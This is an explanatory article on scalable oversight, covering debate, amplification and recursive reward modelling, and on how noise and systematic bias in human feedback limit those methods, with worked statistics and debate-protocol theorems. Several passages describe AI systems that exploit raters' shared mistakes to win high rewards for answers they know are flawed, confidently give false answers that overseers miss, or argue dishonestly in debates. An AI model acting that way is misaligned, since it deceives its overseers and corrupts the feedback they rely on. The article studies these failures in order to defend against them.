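# How noise and bias in human feedback affect scalable oversight

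## How scalable oversight depends on human answers

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for giving accurate feedback on AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Developers train most modern language models partly on human judgement. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. This works as long as raters can tell good output from bad. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. A rater may be unable to tell such a system's correct answers from ones that merely look correct. Scalable oversight uses other AI systems to argue, answer sub-questions or point out flaws, so that people face easier questions than the original. It still depends on people's answers to those easier questions,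 and some of those answers are wrong.

Human oversight is difficult partly because there is so much text to read. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a language model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and only human judgement settles what a passage means. Having experts read a whole contract closely to produce one training label would cost far too much.

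Other tasks are beyond a human grader, however much money is spent. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe economic policy and the security of a large computer network as tasks "beyond human scale". No single person can do them, or take in enough information to judge how well an AI system is doing them. One could judge an economic policy by looking at growth several years later, but feedback that slow is of little use for training. In Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at human level. They expect supervision to get harder as AI moves further beyond human ability, and conclude that people will need AI's help to oversee sufficiently powerful systems. One failure they want to prevent is a system confidently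 giving false answers that humans check and fail to catch, even though the system has the knowledge to tell that they are false.

### Three proposals from 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. For example, if the question is where to go on holiday, Alice might propose Alaska and Bob might propose Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends at a statement the judge can assess, once the other side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind. A complete comparison would also cover beaches, weather and much else, but the debate follows a single line of argument,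 on the reasoning that a strong opponent would have steered towards any weak point. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge decides only the last disputed step, and that decision determines the reward for the whole debate.

In amplification, the method of Christiano and colleagues, a person (H) tackles a question too hard to answer alone by posing sub-questions to copies of the current model (X). After a fixed number of sub-questions, H combines the replies into a final answer. X is then trained to produce that answer directly, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. Because human time is scarce, another model (H′) learns to imitate the person's choices and generates the training data in their place. Human judgement therefore enters at every step, in choosing each sub-question and in combining the replies. The 2018 experiments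 used a hand-coded program instead of a person on five toy algorithmic tasks. They showed that the training loop can work but did not show what happens when the person makes mistakes.

In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to score well on the predictions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained this way help the user assess other agents. Agent A₁ learns a task that the user can assess alone; at step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user assess the work of agent Aₖ. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, the user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on the characters, each trained on the user's ratings. The scheme assumes that assessing a result is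 usually easier than producing it. The paper compares it to a company in which the user "plugs into every part of the hierarchy". A user who judges plot summaries poorly would thus train a poor summariser, and then rely on it when rating novels.

The effect of a human error differs between debate and amplification. Irving and colleagues point out that people give feedback on the whole game in debate and on each step in amplification. One wrong verdict can therefore make the wrong side win an entire debate, whereas one wrong answer in amplification spoils only one of a great many steps. To save human effort, all three proposals use a model trained on human answers in place of the person most of the time. In debate this model predicts the judge's verdict, in amplification it is H′, and in recursive reward modelling it is the reward model.

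### The human oracle and the full computation

Theorists describe the human contribution with a function called the human oracle:

H : X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. If the question is whether clause 14 of a contract caps the supplier's liability, H might return "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Each query draws one answer from that distribution. H can represent one person or a panel.

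The other ingredient is M, the full computation, which is all the questioning and reasoning that would settle the matter if it were practical to run. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes M for debate as a procedure that generates every possible argument and counterargument, follows each to the end, and has a simulated human judge assess every end point. If each claim splits into ten and the splitting goes six levels deep, M needs a million judgements, while a debate follows one path and needs only one. The protocol is supposed to reach the same result as M with a tiny fraction of the work. In the version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a limited party called the verifier does the checking and asks the oracle only a few questions. In the contract example,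 a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences however long the contract is.

The same picture applies to amplification, where M amounts to an exponentially large team of copies of H, and the trained model approximates the team's collective behaviour. It fits recursive reward modelling more loosely, because Leike and colleagues offer only an analogy with nested logical statements, in which one agent proposes something, an assistant responds, and the user evaluates the pair.

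Two probabilities, completeness and soundness, state what a good check consists of. In the definition of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice argues that a claim x is true, Bob argues that it is false, and the verifier V outputs 1 if it accepts the claim. For fixed numbers c and s with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0, the protocol must satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: if x is true, an honest Alice secures P[V = 1] ≥ c against every possible opponent.
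- Soundness: if x is false, an honest Bob holds P[V = 1] ≤ s against every possible opponent.

The opponent may have unlimited computing power. When human answers never vary, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. When they vary, the definition requires only a gap between c and s, and running the protocol several times and taking the majority outcome can widen it.

Here, a claim counts as "true" if M, given H's answers, accepts it (with probability above ⅔ where chance is involved). The definition refers to no standard outside H, so if people consistently misread a certain kind of clause, a protocol can meet both conditions perfectly and certify the misreading. Buhl and colleagues therefore split their safety argument into two claims, that the trained system reproduces M's output, give or take small perturbations, and that this output is correct. Proofs about protocols support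 the first claim, while the second depends on the quality of human answers, which they expect to be among the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

### Random noise and systematic error

Random noise is variation between answers to the same question that averages out over many independent answers. A teacher who marks the same essay twice, a week apart, may give it 62 and then 66, but the average settles over many markings. Systematic error, or bias, is the error that remains no matter how many times one asks. If a teacher gives extra marks for neat handwriting, a neat essay's average mark will still be too high after a hundred markings. Whether an error is noise or bias depends partly on who answers each time. One teacher's quirk is a bias if that teacher does all the marking, but it becomes noise in a large and varied pool of markers, provided the others do not share it.

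Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists noise, systematic error and cost as separate challenges for oversight. Oversight gets noisier as problems get harder, because experts disagree even when they accept that a correct answer exists. It may also contain systematic errors, such as those from human overseers' mistakes. It gets expensive because it needs specialists or costly experiments.

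Actual raters show both noise and bias. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 online participants checked 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini model for factual accuracy. Single ratings agreed with the reference label 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence raised that to 80.6%. Voting therefore removed some noise, but if every rating had been independent, with a 75.1% chance of being right, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters made the same mistakes on some sentences, although sentences on which they were close to guessing would also lower the majority's accuracy. The reference labels also came from human raters, though more careful ones. An AI rater that the researchers built scored 87.7%, so the typical human overseer was already less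 accurate than the AI on this task.

Inattention adds noise when a tired rater makes a mistake on one item but not the next. It can also cause systematic errors when the task itself makes raters inattentive. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, describes auditors who struggle to stay alert for rare failures because almost all the work they see is sound.

Disagreement between experts is harder to classify as noise or bias. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that current protocols assume a single person can judge each sub-question clearly and correctly. In research, experts will still disagree on some sub-questions, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. Splitting up the problem still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard how far that holds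 as an open question. Disagreement is noise when experts' answers scatter around the right one, but when most experts lean the wrong way and a minority is right, a majority vote will produce the wrong answer.

Missing knowledge and shared habits of thought lead many people to make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. Polling more physicists would have produced the same wrong answer with greater confidence. Irving and colleagues worried from the outset about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also treat the biases of human evaluators as a source of systematic error in oversight.

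Persuasion is another source of bias, and it is hard to avoid because every scalable oversight protocol shows the person AI-written material. When Jain and colleagues showed raters an AI assistant's verdict, explanation and stated confidence, the raters relied on the assistant too much. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence led to more appropriate trust. Overreliance creates bias because raters who follow a confident but mistaken assistant all err in the same direction.

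Random and systematic errors in human answers affect training differently. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. A model that learns to imitate human answers can average out occasional mistakes, but nothing in its data corrects a mistake that appears throughout. A capable model may also exploit the mistake. Anthropic compares such a model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and can learn to write answers that earn high grades while knowing that they are flawed. The danger arises once the model can predict the difference between the reward people actually give and the reward a correct judge would give.

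### What the full computation must do about each

M can access human judgement only by asking H questions, so any protection against human error has to come from those questions. To reduce noise, M must ask H the same question many times and combine the answers. To avoid systematic error, M must ask different questions that bear on the same point but do not share the same fault. In the contract example, M could reduce noise by asking twenty lawyers whether clause 14 caps the supplier's liability. If the wording misleads lawyers in general, M does better to ask what the supplier would owe if a late delivery caused a loss of two million pounds, and to compare the replies. Physicists came to reject the aether in a similar way. In 1887, Michelson and Morley compared the speed of light in different directions instead of surveying opinion.

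Asking different questions is much harder, because it seems to require some idea of where people go wrong. A more modest approach starts with a computation that handles only random errors and adds an explicit assumption about other errors, for instance that H is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.

Repetition and variety both multiply the number of questions in M, and human time is already short. However, nobody runs M in full, so the extra questions take up human time only to the extent that the verifier has to ask them. The approach is therefore practical only if a short protocol can still check the enlarged M with a handful of human answers.

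## What more answers and more varied questions can correct

Repeating a question is the simplest remedy for noise. Suppose n people answer the same yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. The majority then becomes more reliable as n grows. The French mathematician Condorcet studied this in 1785 and argued from it that decisions improve as more people take part, as *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) recounts. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a modern version of the result:

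P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value. The expected share of right answers is p, and the majority is wrong only if the actual share falls to one half or lower. Reducing the chance of that to 1% takes 58 answers at p = 0.7 and about 921 at p = 0.55. The bound overstates the number needed, which exact calculation puts at a little over 30 in the first case and about 540 in the second. Either way, the number grows with the inverse square of the margin over one half, so a quarter of the margin takes about sixteen times as many answers.

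Narrow margins are common. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the replies of two AI models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, 17.6% split the votes 60–40 or closer. If 56% of people prefer one model, an evaluator needs about 731 votes for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Optimising how the votes are spread across prompts hardly helps when all kinds of prompt are about equally informative. These votes record preferences, but the same arithmetic applies to a factual question on which raters barely beat chance.

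When each person is right less than half the time, the bound instead limits the chance that the majority is right. If each person is right with probability 0.3, the majority vote of 58 people is wrong at least 99% of the time.

### Questions that mislead most people

An overseer usually faces a mixture of questions. Suppose that people are right with probability 0.7 on 95% of questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 5%, perhaps because the wording suggests the wrong answer. One answer per question gives an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 68%. Majorities of independent answers give the following results:

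| Answers per question | Accuracy on the 95% | Accuracy on the 5% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 68% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 80.3% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 93.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 95% |

Asking more people the same question and taking the majority answer can raise overall accuracy to 95% but no higher. It lowers accuracy on the misleading questions, where one person is right 30% of the time but the majority of a very large group is always wrong. The vote split doesn't show which questions are misleading, because with unlimited answers every question splits 70–30, whether the majority is right or wrong. An overseer who sent only the close votes to an expert would therefore miss all the misleading questions.

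### Raters who share errors

When raters' errors tend to coincide, statisticians express the cost as an effective sample size, which is the number of independent raters whose average would be as steady as that of the actual group. If c is the correlation between any two raters' errors, the effective size of a group of n is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The formula follows from the variance of the share of right answers. Among independent raters, this variance is proportional to 1/n, but shared errors add a part that does not shrink as n grows. With c = 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 raters to 9.9. No group is equivalent to more than 1/c independent raters, which here is 10.

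Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the effective size for groups of people using three sets of language questions, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question was labeled by 100 people. Ten labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The true correlation may be higher, because Kohli treated the majority label as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people made did not count as one.

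Effective sample size measures how steady the vote is, not how often the majority is right. Aksu proves that the limit on a large majority's accuracy depends on how often shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. If that never happens, the majority still converges on the right answer as votes are added, only more slowly. If it happens on 5% of questions, the majority is wrong on those questions however many people vote.

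A low average correlation between people's errors does not prove that misleading questions are absent. In the mixture of questions above, the correlation between two people's errors across all the questions is only about 0.035. If people were instead right 77% of the time on half the questions and 59% of the time on the other half, average accuracy would still be 68% and the correlation would be almost the same, but repetition would bring accuracy to 100%. *More, better or different?* (2024), a study of jury theorems, makes the general point that correlations between pairs of jurors do not determine how often the majority is right.

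Strong correlation between raters severely limits how much a majority vote can reduce error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses a model in which each rater's answer depends on a score that is partly shared with the other raters and partly individual. If p is the probability that a rater is right, ρ is the correlation between the scores and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the majority's error approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the number of raters grows. For raters who are right 80% of the time, with ρ = 0.6, the error falls from 20% to about 14%, and adding more raters cannot reduce it further. The value 0.6 is close to the average correlation that Li and Hai measured between openly available AI models from different families.

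### Many people or many answers from each

An overseer who can collect only 100 answers could ask 100 people once each or 10 people ten times each. Zhang and Conitzer (2019) analyse this choice in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a theory about how many examples a learner needs to find a rule. In their model there is one correct rule, and each person holds a distorted version of it and answers every question according to that version.

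One example is a pass-or-fail exam with n true-or-false questions, where each marker has a private answer key that contains some mistakes. Having a marker grade more exams reveals more of that marker's key, including its mistakes, but doesn't help anyone find the correct key unless they have other markers' keys to compare it with.

Zhang and Conitzer prove that one answer from each marker is enough to recover the correct rule, provided there are enough markers. They also prove that recovery requires a minimum number of markers, however many questions each one answers. Suppose each entry in a marker's key has a probability η of being replaced by a coin toss, and the overseer accepts a probability δ of failure. The number of markers must then grow at least in proportion to log(n/δ)/(1 − η)², even if the overseer can read every marker's key in full. Halving 1 − η, the probability that an entry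 is not replaced, quadruples this minimum. Above the minimum, asking the same markers more questions can sometimes substitute for adding markers.

The guarantee for one answer per person requires people's versions of the rule to be closer, on average, to the correct rule than to any other. Zhang and Conitzer give the extreme case in which the distortion always turns the correct rule into one particular wrong rule. Everyone then applies the same wrong rule, and recruiting more people only adds evidence for it.

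### Questions that fail separately

Suppose an overseer asks three different questions about the same point, repeats each one often enough to remove the noise, and takes the majority of the three results. If each question misleads people with probability 5%, and these failures are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. With five such questions, it is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If all the questions mislead people in the same cases, the error stays at 5%. If a misconception that affects every version of the question accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points, adding more versions cannot bring the error below 2%.

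Rewording a question is the easiest way to vary it, but often the least useful. A lawyer who misreads clause 14 will probably give the same wrong answer to "Does clause 14 cap the supplier's liability?" and "Is there a limit in clause 14 on what the supplier must pay?" Asking how the clause applies to a concrete case, such as the late delivery, is more useful.

Tests on AI judges give this some support, although they are only indirect evidence about people. When Kohli reworded the instructions given to nine AI models, the panel's effective size went from 2.18 to 2.17 and its accuracy from 72.0% to 72.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and the effective size fell to 1.94. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, used 21 combinations of models and prompts, which together were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had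 a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families, so a new prompt added less than a new family. Kohli found a much smaller difference between same-family and cross-family pairs, which suggests that using models from different developers doesn't guarantee different errors either.

Different questions can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. If the only available copy of a contract lacks a later amendment, twenty good questions about that copy will not reveal the amendment. Aksu proves more generally that no set of checks on one body of evidence can do better than the best possible decision from that evidence. Separate evidence, such as the parties' letters or payment records, is more useful than another reading of the same copy.

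When checks fail independently, they improve reliability quickly. In Aksu's example, an answer starts with a 55% chance of being right, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Passing a check therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by four. The chance that it is right rises to 83% after it passes one check, 95% after two, and 99.9% after five. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, passing it leaves those odds unchanged.

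### Errors that come back when the question is repeated

Computer scientists distinguish fresh noise, where asking the same question again can give a new answer, from persistent noise, where it gives the same answer. Persistent errors can still be random, because chance determined which questions have them. But for someone who can only repeat the question, they are no different from systematic errors.

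In noisy sorting, the task is to put n items in order by comparing two at a time, when each comparison is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains that if errors are independent each time a comparison is repeated, repeating each comparison a number of times proportional to log n and taking the majority gives the exact order with high probability. More refined methods need a total number of comparisons proportional to n log n, the same rate of growth as sorting without errors.

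Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, studied the persistent case, using the example of a football league in which each pair of teams plays once and the better team sometimes loses. For a large league, nobody can recover the true order from the results. Two teams next to each other in the true order should have the same results against everyone else, so only their own match distinguishes them. If the worse team wins 10% of matches in a league of 1,000 teams, about 100 of the 999 neighbouring pairs will have a misleading result that no other match can correct.

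Larger mistakes do show up, because many comparisons provide evidence of them. A team ranked 200 places too high would have lost most of its matches against the teams in between. Braverman and Mossel proved that the order that contradicts the fewest results is close to the true one. With high probability, no team is out of place by more than a constant multiple of log n, where n is the number of teams. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, found a fast method that achieves this bound when fewer than a quarter of comparisons are wrong, and proved that no method can guarantee a bound that grows more slowly with n.

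An overseer who ranks research proposals could use the same approach, since each proposal's position in a ranking depends on many comparisons. The results depend on errors in different comparisons being independent. If reviewers favour long proposals, every comparison between a long proposal and a short one is biased towards the long one, and a long proposal can be ranked far too high without contradicting the other comparisons.

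Persistent noise also matters when a model answers in place of a person, which happens for most questions in debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling. Li and Hai put the same questions to each of 28 language models several times, with the output set to vary randomly. The median correlation between repeated runs of the same model was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs barely reduced the error cost. These were general-purpose models with no special training to imitate human raters, but an overseer still cannot assume that sampling a model again is like asking another person.

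### Repairing a program with its own answers

In one setting, asking different questions can completely correct persistent errors. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) shows how to get reliable answers from a program that is always wrong on a small fraction of its inputs, even if the user does not know which inputs those are.

Suppose a program P is meant to compute f(x), the remainder when x is divided by 7, and gives the wrong answer on 5% of inputs. One of them is x = 100, where it returns 3 instead of 2. Running the program again on 100 gives 3 again. The user instead picks a random number r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts:

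f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If r is 45, the program computes the remainder of 145, which is 5, and the remainder of 45, which is 3. The difference is 2, the correct answer for 100. If a difference is negative, the user adds 7. The inputs come from a fixed range whose size is a multiple of 7, so a sum that runs past the end wraps around to the beginning without changing its remainder.

Because r is random, x + r is also equally likely to be any number in the range. The program therefore has at most a 5% chance of being wrong on each of the two inputs, and at least a 90% chance of being right on both. Although the program may repeat the same error whenever it gets the same input, choosing a new r each time makes the attempts independent, so the majority bound applies. With 45 attempts, the chance of a wrong final answer is below one in a million. The method also works at higher error rates. In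 *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) gives the example of a program that is right four times in five, which makes each attempt right at least three times in five.

The user must first establish that the program is rarely wrong, and the same structure lets them do this without a list of correct answers. One test picks two random numbers and checks whether the program's answer for their sum equals the sum of its answers for each number, again counting in sevens. Passing this test is not enough, because a program that always returns 0 passes every time, so a second test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the answer. People's answers can also be perfectly consistent with one another but still wrong.

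Self-correction works for functions that are randomly self-reducible, meaning that f(x) can be calculated from the values of f at other inputs, each of which is random when taken alone. Warmbrand lists integer multiplication, modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication over finite fields among these functions.

Nobody knows of such a structure for the questions people answer in scalable oversight. An overseer cannot add a random clause to clause 14 to produce a typical piece of contract language, then recover the meaning of clause 14 by subtraction. Answers to questions close enough to clause 14 to settle its meaning may repeat the same misreading, and random clauses from other contracts reveal nothing about it. Some human questions are logically linked, for example when two of them cannot both be answered yes. Such links can expose a contradiction, but they usually do not show which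 answer is wrong, and they miss mistakes that are consistent with each other.

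## Proofs about debate when human answers vary at random

A debate can check a long computation with few human answers, even when those answers vary at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2023 for a protocol they call doubly-efficient debate. The protocol is efficient for both the verifier, who asks people few questions, and the honest debater, who needs little more computation than solving the problem directly would take. The dishonest debater loses more often than not, even with unlimited computation.

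The protocol is simplest when people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out every step of the computation M, including her prediction of each human answer. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, which requires at most one human answer. If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by running M himself.

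This scheme fails when human answers vary at random. Suppose 75% of people would say that a study has a clear flaw. If Alice writes "flawed", a single human answer will contradict her a quarter of the time, even though she predicted the more likely answer. A dishonest Alice could also write "not flawed" whenever that helped her case, because some people would say so.

### Stating a probability instead of an answer

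In the version for random answers, Alice states how likely each answer is, and chance picks the answer. She claims that M accepts with probability at least ⅔, and Bob disputes this. M has T steps, each of which produces a 1 or a 0 ("yes" or "no" when the step is a human question). Each step goes as follows:

1. Alice states a probability p̂ that the step produces a 1, given the earlier results on which it depends. For a human question, p̂ is the share of people who would answer yes.
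2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no greater than p̂, the step produces a 1. Otherwise it produces a 0.
4. Bob either accepts the step, and the debate moves on, or challenges it, and the debate stops.

If Bob never challenges, the result of the last step decides the debate. If he does, the verifier asks many people the disputed question and compares p̂ with the share who say yes. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise Bob wins.

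Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. This plan is M, and whether a study has a clear flaw is a question for H. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and states a probability of ¾ that a person would call it flawed. If Bob challenges her, the verifier asks human raters about that study alone, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed.

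The verifier needs human answers only after Bob challenges Alice, and an honest Bob rarely challenges an accurate Alice. In the proof, the chance of a needless challenge is below 2% for a whole debate. People also take part only during training. Once the system is in use, Alice and Bob still debate, but without human answers, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

### Questioning separate copies

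The random numbers are useless if one debater sees the other's number before choosing their own. If Alice has supplied 0.7 and Bob wants a result of 0.3, he can answer 0.6. The protocol prevents this with cross-examination, which lets the debaters and the verifier question independent copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. A copy of Bob that has not seen Alice's number cannot adjust his number to it. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other.

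Cross-examination came out of experiments at OpenAI in 2019, in which people debated physics questions before a judge who did not know the subject. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe dishonest debaters who escaped objections by claiming to have meant whatever suited them. Questioning separate copies of a debater makes this harder. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent a fixed flaw to attack, or risk the copies contradicting each other. With a language model, an overseer can get an independent copy by deleting earlier messages from the model's input.

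Cross-examination also lets the verifier read only the part of the transcript that contains the disputed step and the few earlier results it depends on.

### Small errors that add up

Nobody can state or measure a probability exactly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. A dishonest Alice can exploit this by shifting every probability slightly in her favour. Bob can challenge only one step, and the error at that step may be too small to detect.

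Errors of size 1/T can change the outcome of a computation with T steps. Suppose M has people judge whether each of a contract's 1,000 clauses is sound, and accepts only if every answer is yes. If people always say yes, M always accepts. If each answer instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being no, M accepts with probability (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. For a contract with T clauses and a 1/T chance of a no on each, the probability is (1 − 1/T)^T, which stays close to 37% as T grows.

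Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit how sensitive M may be. M is K-Lipschitz at H if, for every other oracle H′:

max over x of |P[M accepts x with H] − P[M accepts x with H′]| < K × max over z of |P[H(z) = 1] − P[H′(z) = 1]|

Here x is any input to M and z is any question to the oracle. If the probability of each oracle answer changes by at most one percentage point, M's chance of accepting changes by less than K percentage points. Every computation with T steps meets this condition for some K proportional to T, but the protocol is useful only when K is much smaller than T.

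Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate low and high sensitivity with the mean of many yes-or-no answers and their XOR, which records whether the number of yes answers is odd. If 1,000 people answer and each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flipped, the expected mean moves by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but the XOR is correct only 57% of the time because a single flipped answer reverses it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such a statistic almost meaningless, since nobody could measure it reliably even by asking every person.

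The contract check is more troubling, because people do want to know whether every clause is sound. M becomes less sensitive to errors if it takes the majority of several answers about each clause. With nine answers per clause, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has practically no effect on the outcome. But voting makes M more sensitive to small errors on a question that divides people almost evenly, because a shift from 51% to 49% reverses the majority of a very large group.

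### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2, the main result about random answers, covers any M that takes T steps and is K-Lipschitz. It states that a debate protocol with cross-examination exists with these properties:

- The verifier asks H a number of questions of order K², however large T is.
- Each honest debater needs computing time of order K²T log T.
- Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the honest side wins at least three debates in five.

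Most of the chance of a wrong outcome comes from M itself, which by assumption accepts true claims only somewhat more than ⅔ of the time and false ones somewhat less than ⅓. If Bob never challenges, the debate amounts to one random run of M, so an honest Alice can lose by bad luck. The proof also allows for unlucky samples and for small errors in the stated probabilities, which change the probability of acceptance by at most 1/150. A true claim is therefore accepted with probability at least (⅔ − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues round down to 3/5. A false claim is accepted with probability at most ⅓ + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50, or exactly 2/5. By the bound for majority votes, the majority outcome of 231 such debates would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

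The factor K² comes from sampling. An average of n answers typically misses the true share by an amount proportional to 1/√n. If M is K times as sensitive, the verifier must measure each share K times as precisely, which takes K² times as many answers.

Running M directly would take at most T human answers, so the debate saves human time on long computations only if K² grows more slowly than T. If M asks 10,000 questions and K is 100, K² is also 10,000 and the debate saves no human time. For the XOR, or for the contract check without voting, K is roughly T, so the debate would need on the order of T² human answers, far more than asking every question once would take.

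### How many people a challenge takes

The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up to a whole number. After a challenge, the verifier collects

r = 192d² log 100

answers and rules against Alice if their average differs from her stated probability by 1/(4d) or more. With K = 1, d is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. The logarithm is natural, so r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million answers to one question. Unless M itself had more than 20 million human questions, it would be cheaper to ask them all.

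Those constants were chosen for the proof and don't indicate how many answers would be needed in practice. The proof uses a general bound that is loose here. Hoeffding's inequality would give the same assurance with about 3.3 million answers, and a protocol that tolerated larger errors would need far fewer.

The caffeine example shows what a looser standard would cost. To measure a share of ¾ to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the verifier needs

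1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 288 raters.

Suppose the verifier uses 288 raters and accepts any difference under five points. If Alice states 75% and is exactly right, she survives a challenge about 95% of the time. If she states 75% but the true share is 65%, she loses about 96% of the time. Bob can therefore safely challenge errors of ten points or more and let smaller ones pass. With K = 1, ten-point errors at every step would raise a false claim's chance of acceptance from ⅓ to at most 43%, so the honest side would keep its advantage. With K = 2, the same errors could raise it to 53%, which would eliminate that advantage. A few hundred raters per challenge are enough only when M is very insensitive to changes in individual answers.

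The debaters must also meet a strict standard. For K = 1, the proof has an honest Alice state each probability to within 1/1,200 of the true share. To do this, she draws 192d² log(100T) simulated answers at each step, or about 50 million when T is 1,000. These require computation but no human time. But if a model's estimate of human opinion is off by one percentage point, drawing more answers from that model will not correct it, and an Alice who followed the protocol in good faith could lose to a challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may overstate how accurate AI systems are, and they leave open whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

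They also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise anyone in doubt to trust those over the ones in the paper. The figure of 20 million therefore applies only to the written proof. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the accompanying code, proves that the protocol is correct and counts only questions to the oracle when measuring the work required. It takes its random numbers from an outside source, so the debaters do not have to generate them together. The code gives 3/5 for both completeness and soundness, which puzzled one mathematician when Irving (2023) announced the formalization in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. Irving explained that both figures are probabilities of success and only need to exceed one half. A 3/5 chance of rejecting a false claim is the same guarantee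 as a 2/5 limit on the chance of accepting it.

### How much of a debate the verifier must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect, in the worst case, to decide a question correctly. The bits can come from the input or from the debate transcript, which may be far too long for anyone to read.

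For a computation built from s two-input logic gates, the verifier needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads that gate number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is 23 bits. The verifier can't do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input requires reading at least log₂(n) bits. Letting the verifier choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits if the error rate is to stay below a third.

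Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to every problem that debates of reasonable length can settle with an efficient verifier. For these problems, the number of bits the verifier reads grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. However, their model gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes the verifier reads those bits without error. They leave open, among other problems, how human judgements would change the number of bits.

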